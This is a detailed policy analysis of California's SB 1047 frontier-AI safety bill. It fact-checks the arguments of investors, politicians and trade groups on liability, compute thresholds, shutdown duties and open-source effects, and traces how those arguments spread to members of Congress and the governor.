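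In August a16z made a narrower argument. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct", but said the legal standard was willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question. It then pointed out that executives would have had to swear to a yearly certificate describing the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. These are estimates, and honest experts could differ widely on them. a16z warned that officers might face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

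That last step doesn't follow, because the certificate was about harms a model might "reasonably" cause. Likelihood therefore did matter, and leaving out a remote danger in good faith is not a knowing lie. But the worry had some basis. Section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An officer who certified without qualification that a protocol would work, without knowing whether it would, could have been in legal trouble. Stating the uncertainty could have avoided this.

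The officer also had to certify that the company had complied with all of its duties under that part of the bill, and some of these were vague. One was to protect the model from misuse in ways that were "appropriate in light of the risks". *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an opinion article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that leading researchers disagreed about what would be appropriate, and asked how developers were supposed to comply. An officer who sincerely believed the company had complied would not have committed perjury if a court later disagreed, but might still have been nervous about signing.

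a16z also predicted that lawyers would tell start-ups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial disclosures, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure went with worse decisions by analysts. This is a plausible criticism of the certificates, but a much milder one than the threat of prison.

a16z also complained that software developers had never had to swear to a product's risks before it went on sale. That objection did not fit the July text, which required the first certificate within 30 days after release. The 5 June version required a sworn certificate before training, but only from developers who chose to claim an exemption. It also protected those who made a good-faith error if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied.

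So the different versions of the claim deserve different verdicts. The founders' version was false. a16z's earlier statement that the bill would impose "in some cases criminal liability on model developers" was literally true but misleading in context. The introduction to the transcript did explain that the crime was misrepresenting a model to the state, but in the interview Midha treated it as criminal liability for what downstream users did. NVCA's wording, imprisonment for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities", was roughly accurate if readers took it to mean deliberate misrepresentation. (NVCA was less careful about fines, and quoted the June formula that the July text had already narrowed.)

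### Proving that a model could not be misused

Midha said the bill required developers to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities it listed. He called this an impossible standard, since nobody can prove a negative.

The version of the bill in print that day contained no such duty. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" by giving "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Reasonable assurance did not require certainty. The exemption was optional, and a developer without it could still train the model under a safety protocol, as long as the safeguards gave reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

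Midha's claim would have been closer to the truth a few weeks earlier. According to the amended text on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, until the amendments of 5 June a developer who wanted the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. This was a stricter test, though "reasonably" still softened it. Lovely was therefore wrong to write that the bill "only ever" required reasonable assurance. Midha may have been working from the older draft, because his podcast came out on 6 June. But the speakers also discuss the $100 million floor, which Wiener added in the same set of amendments, so a16z knew the text had changed.

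Other opponents made a similar mistake. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* described the exemption as a requirement to "guarantee" that models could not be misused. The exemption was optional, and it required reasonable assurance, not a guarantee.

Wiener did not address Midha's claim separately in his letter. By August, the Assembly had removed the exemption and a16z had stopped making the claim. The firm now argued that the bill gave developers almost no guidance on what "reasonable assurance" meant. Wiener had already answered a similar complaint from Y Combinator, saying that he had worked hard to make the language clear, that any bill's language could be improved, and that he wanted the firms to suggest alternatives. In its reply, a16z did not suggest an alternative to "reasonable assurance."

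This criticism was nonetheless fair. Judges apply words like "reasonable" all the time, but in most fields they can look at what competent professionals normally do. In 2024 there was no settled practice for testing whether a model might help someone cause mass casualties, and a16z was right that auditors and developers lacked standard benchmarks. The bill also required developers to give assurance about versions of the model that other people had modified, and the committee's staff doubted that this was possible. Lovely accused a16z of "outright lies" but acknowledged that Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, and Dean Ball had criticized the bill in good faith.

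The investors went too far when they applied the vagueness argument to ordinary software. Y Combinator suggested that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to social media recommendations. a16z thought the definition of artificial intelligence could include "a wide array of ordinary tools". That definition was very broad, but as Wiener answered, a model also had to pass thresholds for computing power and cost before the bill covered it, and ordinary software fell far below them.

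### Which start-ups the bill could have covered

a16z wrote that SB 1047 "applies to startups". Wiener wrote that it covered "only large labs, not startups". Neither statement was quite right.

A newly trained model was covered only if it passed both the FLOP threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. A fine-tuned version of a covered model needed only to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP. There was no cost floor for fine-tuning in the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered in June or, according to the summary that the law firm Orrick (2024) published on 19 July, in the July text.

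In one passage of his letter, Wiener correctly wrote that a developer had obligations only after spending $100 million on training or using "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning. Elsewhere he left out fine-tuning and said that only models costing more than $100 million were covered. The committee's staff said much the same. The claim was defensible in a narrow sense, because the model that a start-up fine-tuned would itself have cost more than $100 million, though another company would have paid for it.

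The amount the start-up would have had to spend depends on the price of computing. Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. It then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 69.4 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Reaching 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 20.8 million chip-hours and costs about $42 million.

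The assumed speed is about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2024. That is realistic for a big training run because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The price is much less certain, so the table keeps the speed fixed and varies the price. In 2024, renting an H100 cost from around $2 an hour in cheap or long-term deals to well over $4 at the large cloud companies' list prices. The bill used an average market price.

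| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1.44 | $100 million | $30 million |
| $2.00 | $139 million | $42 million |
| $3.00 | $208 million | $63 million |
| $4.00 | $278 million | $83 million |
| $4.80 | $333 million | $100 million |

The missing floor would have mattered only at prices below $4.80, where a company could have become the developer of a covered model by fine-tuning for less than $100 million. The $42 million figure is toward the low end of what a start-up would have paid in 2024, and $60 million or $80 million would have been just as plausible.

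Few start-ups could spend that much on one fine-tuning run. At $2 an hour, a young company with $1 million for computing could buy about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the fine-tuning threshold. It would also have needed a covered model to start from, and Wiener said that no publicly released model had yet been trained with 10^26 FLOP. No start-up would therefore have been covered through fine-tuning that summer. A typical company in Y Combinator's program would have been far below the threshold, but the rule might soon have applied to a company that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars and wanted to adapt a very large open model from Meta or another developer.

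Start-ups that trained their own models could also have been covered. a16z called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", claiming that even early-stage AI companies routinely had training costs above it. Its evidence was the amount such companies had raised from investors. But that money also pays for salaries, experiments and several models, while the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train one. "Routinely" was an exaggeration, although a few of the best-funded start-ups might have passed the threshold with a single model, as Imbue expected to do one day.

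The firm also misread the bill in ways that made it look much broader than it was. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The companies had trained these three models from scratch, so the threshold for them was 10^26, which none had reached.

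a16z then claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. It based this on the definition of a covered model derivative, which did include lightly modified copies and had no minimum for them. But a start-up that adjusted a covered model slightly, or connected it to its own software, did not become a developer, and the duties stayed with the original one.

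The investors were partly right about how the bill would apply to future models. Midha said that as algorithms improved, smaller models would match the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model and the threshold would "quickly expand" to include them. His argument fitted the earlier draft, which included a benchmark test, but Wiener deleted that test on 5 June. Under the later text, a more efficient model that used less computing power would have fallen outside the bill.

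In August a16z argued instead from the growth of computing. It cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year, and compared the bill's thresholds to American export controls of the 1990s on "supercomputers" that a modern smartphone would outperform. More models would certainly have passed 10^26 FLOP. But as computing got cheaper, training a model of that size would eventually have cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it. For original training, this cost floor prevented the problem a16z saw in the export controls.

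Fine-tuning had no such protection. If the price of computing halved every two years, in line with the Moore's law trend that a16z invoked, a $42 million run would cost about $10 million after four years. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could also have lowered the fine-tuning threshold. a16z was wrong to write that there were "no requirements or guardrails" on this power, because the regulations had to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. But following the science might have led the division to lower the threshold, since the committee's staff suspected that very little fine-tuning could make a safe model dangerous. Start-ups had good reason to want a fixed floor. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener later gave them one of $10 million.

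### The shutdown duty and open-source AI

Y Combinator's founders wrote that the shutdown and safety testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Midha predicted that legal risk would leave American open-source research "completely crushed". The fear was that developers could not shut down copies of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

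Wiener answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. He added that the bill had "never required" developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled, and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". a16z disputed this, citing the bill's wording. The July definition of a full shutdown covered training, "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Control is mentioned only in the phrase about derivatives, so a16z concluded that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, whether they controlled it or not.

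a16z had found careless drafting, but it had much less effect than the firm suggested. The bill defined a derivative to include "an unmodified copy of a covered model". If Meta released a covered model and a university downloaded it, the university's copy would be a derivative that Meta did not control, so Meta would have no duty to be able to shut it down. The words "a covered model" most naturally meant the developer's own original. The Legislature later removed the doubt by adding "controlled by a developer" there too, as the final text on LegiPlex shows.

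But Wiener's "never" was too strong. Before 5 June, the definition covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", which the bill defined as practically any individual or organization. Read literally, this included copies that strangers had downloaded. The 5 June amendments limited the definition to the developer and operators of computing clusters, and added an exception for models released under licenses that anyone could accept without negotiation. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described that exception as a response to the open-source community's worries. The privacy committee then rewrote the definition again. Open-source developers therefore had a real cause for alarm in the spring, even if Wiener had never intended that result, but the amendments had mostly removed that cause by the time the founders signed their letter.

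a16z had two further objections to the shutdown duty. It argued that developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered, so they would have to build a "kill switch" into every model. This is unconvincing, because a company about to buy $100 million of computing power plans the purchase in advance, and the bill calculated the cost at the start of training. The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. But the committee's staff had explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, without putting anything in the model itself. A system for turning off servers needs protection from intruders too, but it would not travel with a downloaded model.

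The greater difficulty for open-source developers was the ban on releasing a model while it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, block some requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Publishing the parameters removes most of these options, so the company must first satisfy itself that other people's modifications will not be too dangerous. The bill could therefore have discouraged companies from openly releasing the largest models, particularly if tests showed that fine-tuning could unlock dangerous abilities.

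That is a serious drawback, especially for start-ups that hoped to build on Meta's future models. But it is much narrower than a ban on open-source AI, because the great majority of open models fell far below the thresholds.

Both sides also exaggerated the bill's other effects on open source. Wiener cited a new advisory committee and a seat on the Board of Frontier Models. a16z replied that the bill contained no actual protections, and that the tax credits under discussion would need separate legislation. It was right about the tax credits, since the committee could only advise the Legislature on them. The committee was also to write guidelines for testing open models that lacked the ability to cause critical harm, and a16z exaggerated when it claimed that these could only add to open-source developers' burdens. A court might have cited the guidelines in a later dispute, as a16z feared,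 but they could just as easily have helped a small developer show that its model was harmless.

### Companies leaving California

The founders wrote that non-Californian companies "will be free from this burden as written" and that this created a "massive incentive" to move. Midha said that most start-ups "will simply have to relocate" to friendlier states or countries. Wiener replied that the bill, like the state's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. A company that left would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. He also dismissed the idea that Miami and Austin were serious rivals.

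The founders misread the bill, which defined a developer as any person who trained a covered model, with no exception for companies based outside California. But a16z noticed that the definition also omitted Wiener's test. It did not require a developer to do business in California, sell to Californians or have any other connection with the state. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so a16z concluded that a company could avoid the bill by leaving California.

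Developers might have escaped part of the bill by leaving California, but a company with many customers in the state could not have counted on it. If a developer in Texas offered a dangerous model to customers in Los Angeles, California could plausibly have argued that the release took place partly in California, so the bill's ban on releasing it applied. The state would have had a harder time enforcing the duties that applied before training if all the work happened in Texas. Courts would have had to settle these questions.

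a16z also argued that the bill burdened commerce between the states so heavily that it violated the Constitution. This sat awkwardly with its claim that developers outside California would be free of the bill, because a law that stops at the border burdens other states less. Lawyers often put forward alternative arguments like these, and the inconsistency doesn't show bad faith. It does make it hard to say which effect the firm really expected.

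a16z cited figures from CompTIA, a technology trade association, to argue that an exodus from California was realistic. The state had ranked ninth for new tech businesses in 2023, and San Francisco and San Jose had both lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023. The firm also named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere. All of this happened before SB 1047. It suggests that some companies found California expensive or difficult, but it doesn't suggest that safety testing for a handful of very large models would have made many more leave.

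The firm's other example supports Wiener's argument more than a16z's. Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union and blamed its regulations. They did so because the EU's rules applied to companies selling in Europe, even those based in California. Wiener said his bill would work the same way. The episode does show a different risk, which Wiener didn't address, that developers might have kept some models out of California. He claimed that predictions of companies leaving never come true, but nobody could have known that in advance. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody could test either forecast.

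### New liability

Midha objected to "imposing civil and criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad". He compared this to holding a carmaker liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car.

Wiener said the investors had falsely claimed that the bill created new liability for start-ups. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis that California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill left existing rights and remedies in place. Wiener described the liability under SB 1047 as much narrower. He wrote that only the attorney general could sue, and only if a catastrophe occurred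 after a developer had failed to test its model or reduce the risk.

He was wrong about the last condition. The attorney general could also act on an imminent threat to public safety. The July text allowed financial penalties even if nobody had been hurt, whereas negligence law requires an injury. A penalty for failing to write or follow a safety protocol was new, so a16z was right that the bill expanded liability.

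a16z's account of existing law was less persuasive. The firm argued that developers faced limited liability because their contracts with users often prevented lawsuits over purely financial losses. But the bill dealt with mass casualties and attacks on critical infrastructure. Most victims of such disasters would have no contract with the developer, and physical injury is not a purely financial loss. The firm also warned that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the attorney general ordered a shutdown. Only a court could have ordered one, after harm or in the face of an imminent threat, though the loss would still have been severe for those start-ups.

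Midha's comparison with cars was partly right. If someone's fine-tuning of a covered model stayed below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible for having guarded against the danger. But Midha was wrong to say the developer was liable for "any misuse", because the bill covered only critical harms and required reasonable safeguards and reasonable assurance. A closer comparison would be a carmaker that had to consider, before selling a car, whether a common modification could make it capable of killing large numbers of people.

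a16z's last line of argument was that the bill was unnecessary. Federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 would have required precautions from the company whose model the attacker used. The firm thought this was the wrong target, and Midha wanted no liability for models at all. Clearer definitions and a higher cost floor could answer many of the investors' complaints, but not that one.

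## How did the investors' case reach elected politicians?

By mid-August 2024, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, had come out against SB 1047. They used several arguments that a16z and Y Combinator had been making since June. Besides founders and form letters, the investors could use hired lobbyists to reach politicians, and they had allies among Democratic donors and at universities.

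Letters and public statements document some of these routes. Journalists reported others without much detail, and a few are only inferred from timing, money or similar wording.

### a16z's lobbyist

a16z hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and a confidant of Newsom, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an angry article published after the veto. Lovely had already written, in an earlier article produced jointly with Transformer, that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers. Because both accounts involve the same newsletter, they don't independently confirm each other. White and Korte (2024), in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, an article for Politico, offered some separate support. They wrote that the bill's opponents had signed up leading lobbying firms and that some of those firms' principals had ties to Newsom, but they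 did not name Kinney or a16z in that connection.

Kinney knew Governor Newsom well. According to a profile in Capitol Weekly, which covers California politics, he worked in the state Senate and the governor's office before co-founding the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors in 2019. In November 2020, Newsom attended Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant, even though he was urging Californians to avoid such gatherings. The outcry helped Newsom's opponents force a recall election the next year.

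The accounts of the hiring are credible, but they don't show what Kinney did for the firm. They give no date or fee and name no official he spoke to. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing the bills they lobbied on and their total spending, but the reports don't break that spending down by bill, so they wouldn't show how hard a company worked on any one of them. Facebook and Google, for example, together spent nearly $800,000 from January through June on lobbying over SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

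### Conway and the other donors

Ron Conway, a veteran start-up investor, was a fixture of San Francisco politics who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, according to White and Korte. Transformer described him as a Democratic mega-donor close to Pelosi and Newsom. Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's 2021 recall and helped organize tech companies to oppose it, according to Astral Codex Ten. Capitol Weekly wrote that he seldom appeared at the Capitol but that Newsom listened to him "on all things tech".

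He also owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, a French company that releases open models, according to Transformer. These holdings don't fully explain his position, since OpenAI opposed the bill while Anthropic helped rewrite it. Astral Codex Ten was unsure whether his investments or a general enthusiasm for innovation mattered more.

White and Korte listed Conway among the wealthy investors who fought the bill. Transformer wrote that he "reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill", but neither article described a particular call or meeting. Transformer also said he had seemingly threatened to ruin Wiener's career over the bill, but it gave too little detail for anyone to rely on such a serious accusation. Conway's opposition is well reported, but his private lobbying is less so. The idea that Newsom was returning a favor for Conway's help in the recall is an inference.

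There is even less evidence about Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and another major Democratic donor. After the veto, he praised Newsom's "leadership". Garry Tan, by then a combative figure in San Francisco's Democratic infighting, said he was grateful to the governor. These statements show that both men welcomed the veto, but not that either had privately asked for it. Astral Codex Ten guessed, without offering evidence, that Newsom owed both men favors, much as he owed Conway.

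Donors can also influence a politician without asking for anything. Catie Stewart, a political consultant, told White and Korte that angering tech donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president. Her claim is plausible, but this kind of influence leaves no record, and she used to work for Wiener, the bill's author.

### Fei-Fei Li's article

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", gave the opponents a respected scientific voice. Fortune published her article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024), on 6 August, four days after the date of Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener. Li argued that no developer could predict every use of a model, so holding the original developer liable for misuse would make developers defensive. She also warned that a "kill switch" would "devastate the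 open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete. Her warning misread the shutdown duty, which did not extend to copies outside the developer's control.

Her other main concern was universities. Students and researchers depend on open models because they can't afford to train large ones themselves, and she feared they would lose access to them. She accepted that academic models were below the bill's thresholds at the time, but she thought the much larger government investment she wanted in university AI would bring academics under the bill too. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, and offered to work with Wiener on a better one.

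Li used the investors' arguments and some of their language, including "little tech", a phrase Tan and a16z had popularized, among the groups she said the bill would hurt. According to Lovely, a16z had invested in her new company, World Labs. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that World Labs had raised $230 million by the time of the veto. Neither Li's article nor its author note mentioned the company or its investor.

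Lovely reasonably criticized this omission, since Li was warning that the bill would harm start-ups while running one that a16z, a leading opponent of the bill, had helped to fund. But the investment doesn't show that a16z asked her to write the article or supplied its arguments. Her case for academic research was her own; she wrote that she had been urging President Biden over the previous year to take a "moonshot mentality" toward AI education and research.

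Li's interests came into question again after the veto, when Newsom chose her to help lead an expert group advising on new safeguards. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a sponsor of the bill, called it ironic to give that job to its outspoken opponents. Li answered in a statement to White and Korte that it would be ironic to design safeguards without the people building AI. If a seat at the table was a conflict of interest for start-up leaders and academics, she said, the same was true of Big Tech's leaders, who had the biggest seat. Her statement defended her role as an adviser but did not address why she had left World Labs out of her article.

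Li could reach the governor directly, without a16z or Congress. White and Korte noted that she had interviewed Newsom on stage earlier in the year, before she publicly opposed the bill.

### The letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, the day after Li's article appeared. She said that she rarely commented on state bills but had not expected this one to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

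Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standard tests for the dangers the bill described. She thought the bill neglected existing problems such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. She predicted that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. She also expected kill switches to "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build on a system its developer could turn off. She added that some companies might leave California or withhold products there, as Meta had recently done in Europe. She supported CalCompute and the protections for whistleblowers, but asked the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

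Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), giving her the same answer about the shutdown duty that he had given the investors. He pointed out that about 30 other AI bills were still before the Legislature, including several on deepfakes and discrimination, and that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those too. He also said her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

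Ro Khanna, who represented part of Silicon Valley in Congress, joined her with a statement on 13 August. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he agreed that AI needed legislation but was concerned that this bill would be ineffective. Two days later, Lofgren, Khanna and six colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* named the others as Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa.

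According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, the members sent the letter shortly before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted, so it dealt with the bill as it stood before the August amendments. They wrote that developers could not fully control what users did with their products, and that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to certify some outcomes without undermining users' rights, including privacy.

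Much of this letter came from Lofgren's earlier one. Both criticized the bill for focusing on "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks". Both also said, mistakenly, that the bill would force companies to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, and that this guidance did not yet exist. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied for Encode Justice that the bill did not require this and that NIST had published guidance in July. Wiener had told Lofgren more precisely on 11 August that NIST had issued a detailed draft but not a final text, yet the claim reappeared in the letter to Newsom four days later. The other members had apparently adopted her case without checking it closely.

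On 16 August, Pelosi issued a statement of her own. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported.

On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, whose district overlapped with Lofgren's. They welcomed the committee's amendments but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They argued that Californians could still download a dangerous open model published in another state, so the government should instead control the physical materials needed to make weapons. They also worried that the few large companies covered by the bill might use their position to shape the rules in their favor, much as Midha had argued in June. The letter did not repeat the claim about kill switches.

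White and Korte reported that Lofgren also contacted state lawmakers personally before a key vote. The Assembly passed the bill anyway.

### Who cited whom

Lovely and Transformer argued that a16z's misleading claims had spread through more respected people until others repeated them as fact. The shutdown argument is the best test of their account because a16z, Li and Lofgren all made it within a week, and the politicians' public statements show some of what they had read.

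Lovely reported in The Guardian that Pelosi had cited both Li's article and the House members' letter. The House letter may itself have cited Li, but this is less certain. The claim that it did so "prominently" comes from Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted.

| Date in 2024 | Statement | Earlier opponents it cited |
|---|---|---|
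| 6 August | Li's article | None by name |
| 7 August | Lofgren's letter to Wiener | Neither Li nor the investors |
| 15 August | Eight House members' letter to Newsom | Li, according to Jacobin |
| 16 August | Pelosi's statement | Li and the eight House members |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo's letter to Rivas | The eight House members |
| Later in August | OpenAI's letter opposing the bill | Pelosi and the House members, according to Lovely |

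The evidence that Li influenced Pelosi, or at least gave her an authority to cite, is therefore good. The evidence that a16z influenced Li and Lofgren is much weaker. Lofgren's first letter came only a day after Li's article, and her staff may well have drafted it before the article appeared. Its footnotes cited other sources, including an academic paper on open models and a federal report that had advised against restricting such models for the time being. The letter and a16z both used the example of Meta's decision in Europe, but that decision had been in the news in July. Lofgren could have taken the shutdown argument from the investors' public campaign, from Li or from a company such as Meta.

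Investors had some contact with Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that their staff "constantly communicate" about AI risks with academics, civil society, companies, open-source developers, venture capital and federal agencies, but they did not name a firm. Lovely reported in The Guardian that an a16z partner was the first to publish the House members' letter to Newsom. If so, someone had probably given the firm an early copy. That would suggest cooperation, but the partner could have received the letter without helping to write it. Transformer's claim that a16z "appears to have the ear of Lofgren" is worded as an inference and goes slightly beyond this evidence.

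Others besides the investors were making these arguments. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report, said the House members seemed to echo both Marc Andreessen and large companies such as Meta. Gandhi, who did not single out investors, complained that the members were repeating industry talking points, "intentional or unintentional".

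Business groups quickly used the politicians' statements. On 9 August CalChamber (2024) presented Li's article and Lofgren's letter together as evidence of growing opposition. NetChoice, a technology trade association, cited the House members in a footnote of its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent with other groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*. Trade associations had been making some of the same arguments since April, but now they could present them to a Democratic governor as the view of Democrats in Congress, which probably made the arguments harder to dismiss as self-interest.

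### The politicians' own reasons

Lofgren had reasons independent of the investors to believe that Congress should regulate AI. Her committee had jurisdiction over it, and she and Eshoo had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, one of the first federal AI laws. They told Rivas that the science committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. When Newsom vetoed the bill, she repeated in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024) that the issue "should be handled at the federal level".

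Lofgren and Eshoo reminded Rivas that they had defended California's privacy laws and clean-air rules when others in Congress wanted to override them. They thought AI needed federal rules because its effects were national and international, and because the United States had to protect its lead over China. Wiener answered that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi added that Congress could override a state law whenever it managed to pass one of its own. Both were good replies to the argument for waiting for Congress, but neither is evidence that Lofgren's preference for federal rules was insincere.

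The House members also had local and financial ties to the industry. White and Korte pointed out that some represented districts where AI companies were headquartered. Lovely calculated in The Guardian that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received more than $4 million in political contributions from the tech industry over their careers. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so these contributions come from employees and political action committees. Google was by far the largest source, at nearly $1 million, and Lofgren's daughter was a Google lawyer. If money or family ties affected the members' views, this evidence suggests the influence came more from Google, which also opposed the bill, than from a16z.

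Pelosi had a possible motive unrelated to AI. Politicians in San Francisco expected Wiener to run for her seat in Congress when she retired, perhaps against her daughter Christine. White and Korte wrote that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to undercut him. Wiener entered the race in October 2025, before Pelosi had announced her retirement, and Politico (2025) covered his campaign as a direct challenge to her. Nothing Pelosi said or wrote in 2024 shows that their rivalry was why she opposed the bill.

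Pelosi's husband also owned between $16 million and $80 million in stocks and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to a 2023 disclosure cited by Lovely. Her spokesperson said that Pelosi owned no stocks and had no part in the transactions. The bill could have affected most of these companies, as developers of large models or suppliers of computing power, but none was an a16z start-up.

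Pelosi was close to Newsom, and she praised him on X less than an hour after the veto. Of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, she was probably the hardest for him to ignore. There is no record of whether she spoke to him about it privately.

### What the polls found

Politicians who opposed the bill went against public opinion. Lovely counted six statewide polls that presented arguments for and against SB 1047, and strong majorities supported it in all six. In an August poll, at least 80% of California voters supported the bill's central idea, that developers should be liable if they failed to take precautions and their model caused a catastrophe. According to Brice, nearly 80% of voters supported the bill in a national YouGov poll in September.

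Lovely acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted these statewide and national polls, which opponents dismissed as biased. The wording mattered a great deal because many respondents were probably hearing about the bill for the first time.

Supporters made the same complaint about the opponents' poll. Astral Codex Ten parodied the poll question as whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would "DEVASTATE INNOVATION" by creating a giant bureaucracy. The parody is no guide to the exact wording, but if the question did describe the bill as a threat to innovation without giving the arguments for the bill, the result would be weak evidence of what informed voters thought.

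The most useful poll is the jointly worded one from September, with 62% in favor, 25% against, and 13% undecided or giving no preference. Lovely describes the collaboration more narrowly than Astral Codex Ten does. In Lovely's account, a polling organization sympathetic to the bill worked with one opponent to test the arguments against it. That is still a better safeguard than either side had used alone. According to Astral Codex Ten, support was strong among Democrats, Republicans, and tech workers, whom the investors' campaign had tried hardest to win over.

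A large majority in a poll does not necessarily put much pressure on a politician. Many people who told a pollster they supported SB 1047 may never have thought about it again, while Conway, a16z and the companies that opposed it were likely to remember what Newsom and the members of Congress did.

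## What did the AI labs want from the bill?

The companies that would have had to comply with SB 1047 disagreed about it. Google and Meta attacked the bill in June. Anthropic offered in July to support it in return for a long list of changes, and OpenAI came out against it in August. Microsoft said it was neutral. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed the bill two days before the Assembly's final vote. Several of these companies had at first let trade associations argue for them, which began well before the investors' campaign.

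### The trade associations

On 26 March 2024, eight business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and including TechNet, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose the bill. Their letter came ten weeks before a16z's podcast and twelve weeks before Y Combinator's letter.

The groups made most of the investors' arguments before the investors did. They objected to developer liability, the shutdown duty and the perjury clause, expected the computing threshold to be obsolete within a year, and predicted that developers would move to other states. They also said the duty to report incidents did not suit open-source models, since a developer can't monitor copies that other people run. Their letter even included the argument that NVCA used in August, about defending against dangerous models made elsewhere.

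This doesn't prove that the investors copied the Chamber, since anyone who disliked the bill could have found the same weak points. But the investors mostly added publicity, because legislators had heard these arguments since the bill's first hearing. The governor's staff had heard them too, because the groups sent a copy of their letter to Newsom's legislative office.

The investors paid less attention to the groups' argument that size was a poor measure of danger because a small model could pose much greater risks than a large one. The groups complained that the bill would therefore miss small harmful models while burdening large ones developed responsibly.

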